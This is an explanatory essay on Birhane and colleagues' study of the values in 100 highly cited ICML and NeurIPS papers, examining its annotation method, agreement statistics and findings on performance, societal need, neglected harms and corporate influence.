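# "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research": what influential papers prioritise and what they leave out

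## What did the study examine, and how did it read the papers?

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers to see which qualities researchers present as desirable, and how often they connect their work to society's needs or to possible harm. They found that researchers argue for their work mainly on technical qualities such as performance, generalization to new data and efficiency. Few explain what societal need their work serves, and almost none discuss the harm it might do.

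Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. Its researchers publish largely at conferences, where other researchers review each submission. The most prestigious long-running conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Acceptance at either is a measure of a researcher's standing, so people write their submissions to win over reviewers from the same community. A submission is therefore decent evidence of what its writers believe that community values. Citations also show which accepted papers other researchers went on to use.

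### Neutrality and scientific values

The study by Birhane and colleagues argues against the idea that machine learning research is value-neutral. They trace this idea to an older habit of calling technology neutral because people can put it to good or bad uses that nobody foresees. They concede that hardly anyone defends the idea in print. Instead, they find looser claims: that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects lie outside the expertise of machine learning researchers, and that the blame belongs with whoever deploys a system on bad data. The position they oppose is therefore somewhat unclear, and much depends on what "value" means.

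The team took its definition from the philosophy of science, where a value of a thing is a property that people consider desirable in that kind of thing. In this sense, accuracy is a value in machine learning research, just as speed is a value in an antelope. The definition is so minimal that no research is free of values, because nobody can recommend a method without recommending it for something. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standard criteria by which scientists choose between rival theories. A defender of neutrality could accept all five and still argue that they are not political, because they concern only the quality of knowledge.

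In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino questioned that reply. Evidence never fully determines which theory to accept, because a theory always claims more than anyone has observed. Scientists close the gap with further criteria such as simplicity or generality, which philosophers have usually classed as "cognitive" and kept apart from social and moral values. Longino doubted that the two kinds can be separated so cleanly. A preference for simple models may be harmless in mechanics, for example, but a model of a human population can be simple because it treats unusual people as noise. The study needs Longino's argument because counting how often researchers praise accuracy can show only that machine learning has values in Kuhn's sense, which few people would dispute. Whether those values carry social content depends on how researchers define and measure them.

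### The team and the versions of the study

The six authors' backgrounds included robotics, language processing, cognitive science, critical theory and community organizing. Abeba Birhane worked at University College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, Pratyusha Kalluri and Michelle Bao in computer science at Stanford, Dallas Card at the University of Michigan's School of Information, William Agnew in computer science at the University of Washington, and Ravit Dotan at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science. They posted a preprint in June 2021 and published the final version in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, held that year in Seoul. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), presented an intermediate version with somewhat different numbers.

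### From 100 papers to a list of values

The team selected the most cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, using citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a public bibliographic database. The ten-year gap let them compare papers over time and made them somewhat less likely to mistake a fashion for a norm. The database introduced small errors. Birhane and colleagues report one paper that dates from 2010 and one that was never published at NeurIPS because it was retracted, but their full list contains two papers from 2010. Errors this small are unlikely to change any result.

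The choice of years matters more, because every paper in the sample appeared before NeurIPS asked for a broader impact section, a passage on the work's consequences for society, in 2020 (NeurIPS, 2021). Papers that didn't mention harm therefore broke no conference rule of that kind. Gupta (2021), in a summary with the same title as the preprint, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, suggested that some of the omissions, especially in the papers from 2008 and 2009, may reflect how recently researchers began to discuss the social effects of AI.

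The annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, where researchers usually explain why their work is worthwhile. Conference papers are short, so researchers have to choose what to include in these sections. The annotators read more than 3,500 sentences, or about 35 per paper. They did not read the methods and experiments sections, so they would have missed any values that appear only there.

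The annotators began with seven values they wanted to be sure to look for, all ethical principles or user rights from earlier literature. They read ten randomly chosen papers sentence by sentence, marking those seven values and adding any others that a sentence "uplifted", the study's word for presenting a property as desirable. They discussed these ten papers until they agreed completely. Then they read the whole set, comparing each sentence with the list so far and deciding by consensus whenever one seemed to call for a new value. By the end, they were checking each sentence for 75 values.

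Some of these overlapped, so the team merged sixteen labels into four. For example, they merged Accuracy and State-of-the-art into Performance, and seven narrower labels, including Low cost, Memory efficiency and Fast, into Efficiency. The published paper reports 59 values in all. Merging affects the ranking, because a paper counts towards Efficiency if it uplifts any of eight labels, but towards Novelty only if it uplifts that one label. All four merged values were among the six most common. Birhane and colleagues also published the proportions before merging, so readers can see how much the grouping contributes.

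Two further judgements concerned each paper as a whole, and for both the team used a scale of four levels. One scale graded the justificatory chain, the reasoning by which a paper links its project to a wider goal:

- the paper mentions no societal need;
- it states a need without explaining the connection;
- it explains the connection to some extent;
- it explains the connection rigorously.

The other scale graded discussion of negative potential, meaning harm that the research might cause or enable. Its four levels were no mention, a mention without discussion, a discussion, and a more nuanced discussion. The annotators tried to be generous, giving the top grade to any discussion as detailed as the ones researchers normally offer about technical implications, whether or not it convinced them.

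The team also recorded the authors' affiliations and the funding each paper disclosed. It defined "big tech" as a fixed list of fifteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI, and "elite" universities as the top 50 in the QS rankings for computer science. For the older papers, it had to use the 2011 ranking, the closest available.

### One sentence, three labels

For example, the annotators gave one sentence in a 2010 paper by Prateek Jain, Raghu Meka and Inderjit Dhillon the labels Fast, Novelty and Simplicity. The paper is about rank minimization, which means finding the matrix with the least independent structure among all those that satisfy certain constraints. In the sentence, the three researchers propose "a simple and fast algorithm SVP" for this problem and add that it provably recovers the right solution under a stated condition. The labels Fast and Simplicity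 come from the adjectives. Novelty applies because the study treats phrases such as "we propose" as an implicit claim to be new. In the merged analysis, Fast became part of Efficiency.

The second half of the sentence promises a proof. The annotators labelled similar promises elsewhere "Theoretical guarantees", but they did not use that label here. Another careful reader might have, and such differences add up over thousands of sentences. The annotators gave the paper as a whole the lowest grade on both scales because it mentioned no societal need and no harm.

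### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators labelled the same text for 40% of the papers, and they agreed on the values in individual sentences 87.0% of the time. Raw agreement can be this high by chance when labels are rare. If two people each marked a given value on 7% of sentences at random, both would mark it on 0.07 × 0.07 of the sentences and both would leave it off on 0.93 × 0.93, so they would agree on about 87%. The 87.0% figure is therefore only weak evidence of consistent labelling if it counts shared blanks as agreement.

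Kappa measures agreement between annotators, corrected for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. On which values each paper uplifts, the annotators reached .45, using a variant that allows several labels per item. Birhane and colleagues call this moderate. It affects how much weight the study's percentages can bear, because they count the papers that uplift each value. Moderate agreement is enough to support the claim that nearly every paper uplifts performance, but it gives little support to a difference of three or four percentage points between values.

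Agreement was higher on the two graded scales, at .60 for societal justification and .79 for negative potential. At .60, people could still disagree about when a passing reference to society becomes a partial justification. The .79 is less reliable than it looks, because only two papers in the sample mention harm and the statistic must depend on very few cases. This hardly matters in practice, since anyone can check whether a paper mentions harm.

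The annotators also agreed on how common the values were relative to one another, with a Kendall's W of .80. To compute W, one adds up the ranks each value received from the different annotators, then divides the spread of these totals by the largest possible spread, which occurs when everyone ranks the values identically. A W of .80 makes the broad order fairly secure, but it would be just as high if all the annotators read too much into the same kinds of sentence.

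This last worry applies to every figure above, because they all measure consistency within one team that built its scheme together and met regularly to discuss it. Gupta asked for a test with a broader set of annotators from various fields. That would be a much better check on whether outsiders understand the labels the same way.

The thesis is a partial substitute because it allows a comparison between two rounds of the team's own work. In it, Birhane reported a Cohen's kappa of .61 for the values, a different statistic from the one in the final paper, and used five levels for societal justification instead of four. One paper in the published list still has a grade of zero, apparently left over from the older scale. The share of papers credited with novelty was 63% in the thesis and 77% in the published study. A 14-point shift between two versions of one analysis suggests that the individual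 percentages are imprecise. But the same six values lead in both versions, with performance first.

### A small sample and a committed team

One objection is that Birhane and colleagues already held critical views of the field, and so may have found what they expected in a hundred papers chosen for their fame. Their reflexivity statement, an appendix in which they describe themselves, partly supports this objection. In it they say they mean to challenge "the cloak of objectivity", list abolitionist community organizing among their backgrounds, and accept that other authors might have identified a somewhat different set of values.

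"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" uses purposive sampling, which means picking documents because they are especially informative. A random draw from ICML and NeurIPS would consist mostly of papers that few people read, and the study is about the ones that set the example for others. This is a good reason for the choice as long as the conclusions are limited to influential papers. The method section keeps to that limit and leaves generalization to future work. The study's conclusion, however, describes machine learning as a whole, and 100 highly cited papers from two conferences are thin support for that.

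The best reply to concerns about the team's commitments is that the labels are public, so anyone can check the annotated sentences for slanted readings. The errors that turn up do not all favour the team's thesis. Among 100 randomly chosen examples in an appendix, two carry the label Beneficence, an ethical term for doing good to others. One is about a training method's "beneficial effect" on test results, and the other is about the "benefits" of a way of defining models. Neither concerns ethics, so both labels make the literature look slightly more ethical than it is. Choosing seven values in advance also helps, because the scarcity of ethical language in the results cannot then be explained by a failure to look for it. The reflexivity statement helps less, because it discloses the team's viewpoint without correcting for it.

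The protection against political bias is also stronger for some findings than for others. A reader with opposite politics would probably still find that the papers emphasise performance throughout and almost never mention harm, but might well grade their societal justifications differently. None of the agreement figures covers the team's interpretation of how the leading values affect the distribution of power.

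Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) later took the opposite approach to sampling in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, drawing 12 abstracts at random from each of 86 publishing venues and labelling one random sentence from each abstract, 1,032 in all. Their sample was broader, but their annotators had less context because they judged single sentences, whereas Birhane and colleagues had read whole sections. Labelling was still hard enough that two annotators worked through one value at a time, and Jiang and colleagues warn that their labels, too, reflect their own subjective assessments.

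## What did the papers emphasise, and what did they leave out?

Birhane and colleagues found that 96% of the papers in the sample have at least one sentence presenting good performance as a reason to value the work. Five other values appear in more than three quarters of the papers. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones from Birhane's thesis. "Building on past work" means connecting a project to earlier research, and "quantitative evidence" means numerical support such as experiments.

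| Value | Thesis | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 87% | 96% |
| Generalization | 79% | 89% |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% |
| Efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% |

A paper counts towards a value if even one of its sentences uplifts that value. The percentages in the table therefore measure how many papers contain a value, not how much weight each paper gives it, and a value can score above 80% while taking up very little of the text. Each paper has about 35 sentences. If one sentence in twenty uplifted a value, scattered at random, the chance that a paper contained none would be 0.95 to the power of 35, or about 17%, so about 83% of papers would count.

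The annotators also applied "uplift" loosely. In their random sample of labelled text, they gave the label Generalization to two admissions that a paper leaves generalization out. According to one, the paper "does not address the test loss", meaning the error on data the model has not seen. The label is defensible, since researchers would hardly apologise for omitting something they thought unimportant, but it lets a paper count towards generalization without offering any. The annotators gave the label Performance to a question about whether it is feasible to "perform optimization" with a reasonable amount of computing, so the 96% is not quite the share of papers that claim good results.

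The same low threshold makes the absences more informative. One sentence would have been enough, yet no paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, all of which the annotators were looking for from the start. Privacy and security were more common. Each had at least 20 labelled sentences, the minimum the team later set for training a text classifier on a value, although a handful of papers on those topics could account for most of the sentences.

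Those classifiers, simple programs that predict a sentence's labels from its words, provide a rough check on whether the ranking holds beyond famous papers. The team ran them on the NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020, and the values came out in a broadly similar order. But most of the classifiers were poor, scoring about 0.5 or less on F1, a measure that combines the share of correct labels a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right, where 1 is perfect. The classifiers for performance, accuracy and state-of-the-art results scored above 0.75, so the check supports little beyond the prominence of performance. It also can't correct for any habits of the annotators, because the classifiers learned from the annotators' labels.

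### Societal need

On the scale for societal need, 68% of papers mentioned no need, 17% stated one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11% explained the connection to some extent, and 4% explained it rigorously. The abstract of the final version combines the last two groups to report that 15% of papers justify a connection to society. Including the papers that only state a need would raise the share to 32%.

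Most researchers instead appeal to problems within machine learning. They want to understand why a training technique works, make models practical on larger datasets, or provide a new benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. The annotators defined social purpose broadly. Their examples include serving more languages, but also "building models with realistic assumptions", which many people would call a technical aim. A narrow definition is therefore unlikely to explain the 68%.

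When researchers named a practical use, it was nearly always in the introduction. They typically wrote that a method helps with detecting objects or classifying text, without explaining why that use was worth the effort, and rarely returned to it. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the connection to society is cursory. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the annotators skipped the experiments, where an application would be most likely to reappear. In one sentence from their random sample, for example, researchers mention tests on face recognition in the sixth section of their paper, though testing a method on faces doesn't explain who needs it.

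The study's appendix lists each paper's grade for societal need. Three papers have the top grade: *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, on training language models across several languages; *Rethinking LDA*, on a method for finding topics in collections of documents; and *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. The paper that introduced PyTorch, a software library used throughout the field, has the lowest grade. The scale measures how researchers argue for their work, so a low grade doesn't mean the work was useless.

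### Possible harm

Discussion of harm was much rarer. Of the hundred papers, 98 mentioned no potential harm, one mentioned it without discussing it, and one discussed it. None reached the top level, which required a discussion that deepened readers' understanding of the harm.

The paper introducing SuperGLUE, a set of tests for language systems, briefly mentions possible harms. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which is about misuse, discusses them. Birhane and colleagues found even these two papers' treatment of harms mostly abstract, giving the example of acknowledging "possible unwanted social biases" without examining the biases of the model in the paper.

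The omissions are most striking where misuse was easy to imagine. The sample includes papers on identifying people in images, face-swapping and video synthesis, but none of them mentions facial surveillance, misleading videos or deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people). One paper promotes its method as "enabling many applications from face swapping to human motion transfer". In the thesis, Birhane cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that the four leading sites for them had more than 134 million views.

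At least ten papers in the sample deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a system misreads them. One of these papers, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, is about ways of attacking a system. All ten have the lowest grade for harm. They discuss attackers, but only as technical opponents, and the scale gives credit only for discussing harm that the research itself might cause or enable. Six of the ten state a societal need. A scheme that counted protection against attack as a social concern would have rated this research more favourably.

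### How the numbers changed between versions

The 2021 preprint listed 67 values and the final version lists 59. Early accounts of the study also give different figures from the final version. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) reports that it found performance in 87% of papers. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts* reported that 71% of papers mentioned no societal need and 3% rigorously connected their work to one, while the final version gives 68% and 4%. Among the six main values, the preprint's abstract names researchers' understanding where the final version has quantitative evidence.

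The figures for all six leading values are between 9 and 14 percentage points higher in the final paper than in the thesis. Both describe samples of the same size from the same conferences and years, so the difference presumably lies in the labelling or grouping, though the final paper does not explain it. Any measurement of change over time would depend on which figure was used. If a later survey found performance in 90% of papers, that would be a rise from the thesis's figure but a fall from the final paper's.

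The team apparently never updated the published list of grades for societal need to match the final results. The list has the same totals as the thesis: 71 papers that mention no need, 16 that state one, 9 that partly justify it and 3 that justify it rigorously, plus the one stray zero. The final figures are 68%, 17%, 11% and 4%, so a reader can't use the list to find out which papers are in each final group, or which paper is the fourth with a top grade. Only the figures for harm are the same in the thesis, the list and the final results.

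### Does silence show indifference?

Birhane and colleagues conclude that these papers favour the needs of researchers and large firms over those of society, and "take this favoritism for granted". But researchers may care about something and still leave it out of a paper.

The simplest explanation for these omissions is lack of space. Conference papers are short, and reviewers want proofs and experiments. This could well explain why so few papers discuss harm at length. It can't explain why 98 don't mention it, because one sentence would have raised a paper above the lowest grade. And if researchers cut that sentence to make room for another result, they must have thought the result mattered more to their readers.

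Subject matter is a better excuse for leaving out social effects. Much of the sample is theory, such as proofs that a training procedure reaches a good solution, and it is hard to say whom such a proof might hurt. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper about why large neural networks work on new data, makes this case in its answers to a conference checklist. It describes itself as "foundational theoretical work" with no known direct path to a specific social effect "beyond the generic effects of progress in learning theory". That seems reasonable for a theoretical paper. However, *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*, a 2018 paper in the sample on a closely related question, has the second-highest grade for societal need, so theorists can connect their work to society when they want to. The excuse also doesn't apply to research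 on face-swapping.

Birhane and colleagues set out to answer, among other claims, the claim that the consequences of research are hard to predict, though they name nobody who defends it at length. It has some force for general methods. A researcher who sped up a linear classifier in 2008 could not have listed everything people would later do with it. Gupta's suggestion that awareness of harm came late is a historical version of the same point, and the published list allows a rough test of it. If a lack of awareness were the main cause, the papers from 2018 and 2019 should look much better than those from a decade earlier, but they don't. Of the 53 newer papers, 51 mention no harm. Sixteen of the 53 state a societal need, against 12 of the 47 older ones, but only five justify it, against seven of the older papers. These counts rest on the older grades, and the differences are too small to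 show a trend. But they suggest that ten years of growing debate about the effects of AI had barely affected the field's most cited papers.

The remaining argument is for a division of labour, in which people who build methods should build them well, and specialists in ethics, or the companies that deploy a system, should judge the consequences. There was no settled agreement about this when the study appeared. In *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) describe debates, at times "quite heated", over what it means to do such research ethically. A division of labour can be sensible if each side uses what the other learns, but Birhane and colleagues point out that a large literature on the harms of machine learning already existed and that these influential papers ignored it. The inventors of a face-swapping method are also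 unusually well placed to know what it can do, so leaving the whole question to others wastes some of the best information.

Birhane and colleagues reply more generally that none of the papers explains why it can't address negative effects. They regard the norm as a choice, and stress that the field "could be otherwise". This is a strong answer to anyone who presents the omissions as considered judgements. No paper in the sample gives readers a reason they could accept or reject, as a sentence like the one in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* would have done.

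The counts are weak evidence that researchers were indifferent to harm, because people seldom explain why they follow a convention, and the conferences did not yet ask for a statement on social impact. A researcher who worried about misuse and one who had never thought about it could have written the same paper. The counts are much better evidence about the field's standards, because they show that a paper could become one of the most cited of its year without mentioning harm. Birhane and colleagues also write mostly about the field, and they left names off the sentences they quote in the main text to direct attention to patterns rather than individuals. "Favoritism" is a stronger charge, since it implies that the field's priorities serve some people better than others. Counting omissions cannot establish that without a closer look at how researchers define performance, generalization and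 efficiency.

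## Do these values favour the already powerful?

Birhane and colleagues argue that influential papers define their leading values in ways that centralize power, either by benefiting people and organizations that are already powerful or by neglecting the least advantaged. A definition can do one without the other, and the evidence differs from value to value.

### Performance and the average

In the sample, researchers measured performance as the share of predictions that a system gets right, giving every prediction equal weight. None discussed any other weighting, although fairness researchers had considered alternatives.

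Suppose a system serves 1,000 people and is right for 98% of the 950 people in a large group and 60% of the 50 people in a small one. It makes 931 + 30 = 961 correct predictions, so its average accuracy is 96.1%. If the two groups count equally, its score is (98 + 60) / 2 = 79%. Improving accuracy by one percentage point for the large group adds 9.5 correct predictions, but the same gain from the small group would require a 19-point improvement. A team competing on average accuracy therefore has little reason to work on the small group's problems.

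An average that gives each person equal weight is not obviously unfair. If one group has 950 people and another has 50, weighting the groups equally makes each member of the smaller group count 19 times as much as a member of the larger one, and somebody has to decide which groups to use. Birhane and colleagues are right that either choice reflects a value. But an average favours the larger group in the data, which need not be the powerful one. If the 50 people were a bank's richest customers, the average would hide the system's failures for them. The argument that averages favour the powerful therefore also depends on disadvantaged people often being the ones missing from the data.

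Datasets are more directly linked to power. Researchers usually reuse a large dataset from earlier work so that they can show an improvement on that work. Birhane and colleagues object that this assumes access to very large datasets, which favours organizations that can afford to collect and process them. They add that the papers ignore whether the people in the data consented, and assume that every example has one correct label. Researchers also use words like "progress" to mean higher accuracy, when such words could equally mean safer systems or more say for the people affected.

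High accuracy can also be expensive. In one of the study's random example sentences, researchers note that an earlier method for automatically designing neural networks used 450 GPUs, the specialized chips that train most modern systems, for three to four days. They were complaining about the cost, so at least some people in the sample saw it as a problem.

### Generalization, efficiency and novelty

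Researchers typically claim that a method generalizes after testing it on several datasets or tasks, and they rarely explain why they chose those. Birhane and colleagues think this is weak evidence for a broad claim. They also think that valuing generalization encourages institutions to gather data from many fields and build one model for every setting, when some settings might need a different technology or none. They worry, too, that a model that treats new cases like old ones can repeat past injustices. These concerns are reasonable, but they show how generalization could neglect unusual needs more clearly than they show how it enriches anyone.

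Of the 84% of papers that value efficiency, only 15%, or about 13 papers, value needing few resources. More often, researchers present efficiency as a way to use larger models or datasets. Birhane and colleagues compare this to Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently often increases total consumption of it. Many papers offered evidence that efficiency helps with scaling up, but none offered evidence that it helps communities with few resources or reduces hardware use or carbon emissions.

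The study's ten random examples of efficiency are less one-sided. Only two mention scale, one describing a system that runs on thousands of machines and the other a dataset of more than 100 million film ratings. A third reports a network with 8.4 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than its best rival, which would suit a small laboratory. The other seven praise methods as fast, simple or efficient without saying what the efficiency is for. Ten isolated sentences can't overturn a reading of whole sections, but they suggest researchers often left the purpose open. The 15% may also understate researchers' interest in saving resources, because the merged Efficiency category includes low cost and memory efficiency.

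Novelty nearly always meant a new method or theorem. Very few researchers promoted their paper for applying an existing method to a new area or making a philosophical argument, and they seldom criticised the datasets or goals of earlier work. According to Birhane and colleagues, a researcher who exposes a harmful dataset gets little credit for novelty, yet still faces pressure to test new methods on it. This would help preserve the definitions of the other values, whoever benefits from them.

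### The advantage of data and computing power

Ravit Dotan, one of the six authors, had already made a related argument with Smitha Milli in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020). They pointed out that different kinds of model do well under different conditions. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, typically needs a lot of data and computing power, while older methods can often do better with small datasets. Which kind looks best therefore depends partly on the conditions under which researchers compare them.

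Dotan and Milli's main example is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a deep learning system, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Deep learning systems had already won four other image competitions since May 2011, but those wins didn't change the field nearly as much. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size made the difference. Its 2010 edition had 1,461,406 images, against 19,737 in the better-established PASCAL VOC challenge. After AlexNet, more researchers came to expect progress from larger datasets and faster chips, both of which suit deep learning. Organizations that could afford both gained an advantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

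Deep learning went on to succeed in many other fields, so researchers seem to have judged its capability correctly when they backed it. But those successes usually needed large datasets and powerful computers too, so they don't affect the claim about who benefited.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to measure the effect. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 and treated the 2012 contest as a natural experiment. To estimate what would have happened at ten AI conferences without the sudden rise of deep learning, they combined conferences outside AI into a statistical stand-in that matched the AI conferences before 2012. Compared with this estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference each year, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300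 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published 5 fewer.

This is better evidence than a simple trend, because it allows for changes that affected all of computer science. But it assumes that the rise of deep learning did not affect the other conferences. If firms and leading universities moved researchers into AI from other areas, their output at the comparison conferences would have fallen, and the method would exaggerate the effect. Some of the raw counts are striking even without the model. Microsoft had 3,302 papers at the AI conferences over the twenty years, more than all of America's historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions combined.

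### Who writes the influential papers?

Birhane and colleagues found a similar change among the most cited papers. They counted a paper as having a corporate affiliation if at least one author worked at a company, and a corporate tie if it had such an author or company funding.

| Share of papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate affiliation | 24% | 55% |
| Big tech affiliation | 13% | 47% |
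| Corporate tie | 45% | 79% |
| Big tech tie | 21% | 66% |

The study's introduction gives the rise from 21% to 66% straight after the affiliation figures, so the two measures are easy to confuse. Each period had about 50 papers, and the number with a corporate affiliation grew from roughly a dozen to nearly thirty. Of the newer papers, 81% still had a tie to a university.

Of the papers with university affiliations, 80% involved an elite university. The best-known universities produce a lot of research anyway, so this figure should be compared with their usual share. Ahmed and Wahed's averages imply that the top 50 universities had an author on about 35% of papers across computer science. The two figures are based on different rankings and denominators, but the gap is large enough to suggest that elite universities are especially prominent among highly cited papers.

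Companies were also better represented among the most cited papers than in the field as a whole. Of the most cited papers from 2018/19, 55% had corporate affiliations. Birhane and colleagues cite Ahmed and Wahed's count, in which the share of corporate-affiliated papers rose from 10% at both ICML and NeurIPS in 2005 to 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS in 2019.

More recent figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten conferences, including ICML but not NeurIPS. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These numbers are low because they leave out papers by company employees that acknowledge no funding. The study also found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers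 with other funding and 2% of those with none.

That comparison overstates industry's advantage. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so the citation threshold differs between groups, and larger groups tend to score lower on this ratio. The median citation counts are a fairer guide: 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none. By this measure, industry-funded papers have about twice as many citations as papers with other funding, not three times as many. Industry-funded papers also cited one another more than average, though this tendency was even stronger within the other two groups.

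Companies dominate influential models much more than they dominate papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, they produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), while universities working alone produced one. Researchers at Epoch AI compile the list by hand and include models for advancing the state of the art, among other reasons, so it tends to favour organizations that can pay for very large training runs. In science, however, most AI models come from academic and government institutions, according to Chapter 5 of the report.

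### From papers to surveillance patents

Authorship can't show what happens to research after publication. Three of the six authors, Kalluri, Agnew and Birhane, later studied this in computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew et al., 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers published at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

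They read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, while only 1% of each dealt exclusively with something else. For the full collection, they counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any word from a list indicating the targeting of human bodies, spaces or other personal data. Of the papers cited in patents, the share cited in surveillance patents rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s.

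The number of such papers rose more than fivefold. Most of that growth came from a general rise in the number of computer vision papers cited by patents, which grew about 3.5 times, from 664 to 2,327. The shift towards surveillance accounts for the rest. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025, and the publisher's press release, posted on Scimex as *Big Brother IS watching you!*, includes the 90%, the 86% and the fivefold rise. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane now works, named Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT as the institutions producing the most surveillance research.

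The definition of surveillance is very broad. It could easily include a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians, which has to mention people, or one for a system that monitors traffic. The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, but this mainly removes words with other meanings, such as "store" in the sense of computer memory. A patent may also cite a paper without depending on it, and many patented inventions never reach the market. The 79% is therefore better evidence that patented computer vision is mostly about people than that four-fifths of it is used to watch them against their will.

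Still, the patents describe uses that the papers may leave out. A paper on detecting "objects" may never mention people, while a patent that cites it describes tracking them. Kalluri and colleagues also found papers that explicitly count human bodies as "objects". This weakens the excuse that researchers could not have foreseen the uses of their work, at least in computer vision. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, have since looked for military and surveillance ties in the sponsorship of the field's conferences.

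### Did companies shape the values?

Birhane and colleagues show that the leading values and corporate ties coexist in influential papers, but not that one causes the other. They are mostly careful about this distinction, calling the growing corporate presence "consistent with" values that centralize power and attributing causal claims to others, including Abdalla and Abdalla, who compared big tech's influence on universities to big tobacco's.

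The emphasis on performance was already almost universal in 2008 and 2009, so the later growth in corporate research can't have created it. Of the 100 papers in the study, 96 uplift performance. Even if the other four all came from 2008 and 2009, 43 of the 47 papers from those years, or 91%, would still uplift it, while only 24% had a corporate affiliation. The growth in corporate research could have changed what researchers meant by performance, for example by making them expect larger datasets. Companies may also have had some earlier influence, because 45% of the older papers already had a corporate tie.

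Causation could run the other way. If a field already rewards accuracy on large datasets, companies with data and computers will do well in it and invest more. Birhane and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that the field's values may help big tech achieve its objectives. Or the values and corporate ties could have a common cause, such as the success of deep learning, which made large datasets more useful to researchers and research more profitable to companies. Under all three explanations, we would expect the values and corporate ties to appear together.

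A better test would compare papers with and without corporate ties from the same years. Nearly every paper mentions performance, so researchers would need to compare how papers define their values, not just count them. They would need to look at how large the datasets are, whether papers report results for separate groups of people, and whether they use efficiency to save resources or to scale up. If university papers without company funding made the same choices, corporate influence would be a less likely explanation, although those researchers might be copying standards that companies had set.

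### Could the same values spread power?

Efficiency can help people with small budgets. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to reduce the cost of training, describes the amount of computing power required as an obstacle to wider participation in AI. Generalization can help too. A language with few written texts can't support a large model of its own, but a model that applies what it learned from other languages may serve that language's speakers fairly well. Insisting on a separate system for each community could leave the poorest communities without one.

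Recent developments offer some support for this view. Stanford HAI reports that the cost of computing on GPUs has fallen by more than 99% since 2006. It also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Uploads of models to Hugging Face, a site where people share them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Google and Meta were once the main sources of the site's most popular models, but now account for a fairly small share of downloads of such models.

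Computing power may also matter less to researchers than the argument assumes. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about talent and data than about access to computing, with few differences between universities and industry. This suggests that computing power is not the only barrier. But the survey would have missed people who couldn't afford to enter the field, and those who stayed may have chosen projects to fit their machines. The concern about data also fits the complaint by Birhane and colleagues that researchers take large datasets for granted.

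Meanwhile, a few organisations still control the most powerful systems. Training compute for notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude even as computing has become cheaper, as Jevons paradox would suggest. Stanford HAI found that a single Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading AI chips, and that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. Developers can download and adapt many of the models but usually can't reproduce them. Dotan and Milli anticipated this kind of dependence in their example of golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. They argued that even if the rice is cheap, farmers who adopt it come to rely on a product they would not otherwise need.

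A small laboratory can now do far more than it could ten years ago and still fall further behind the largest companies, because access and relative power are different things. Efficiency has probably improved access a great deal, but its effect on relative power depends on who can make the most of the savings. Organizations that can buy more chips have a clear advantage there.

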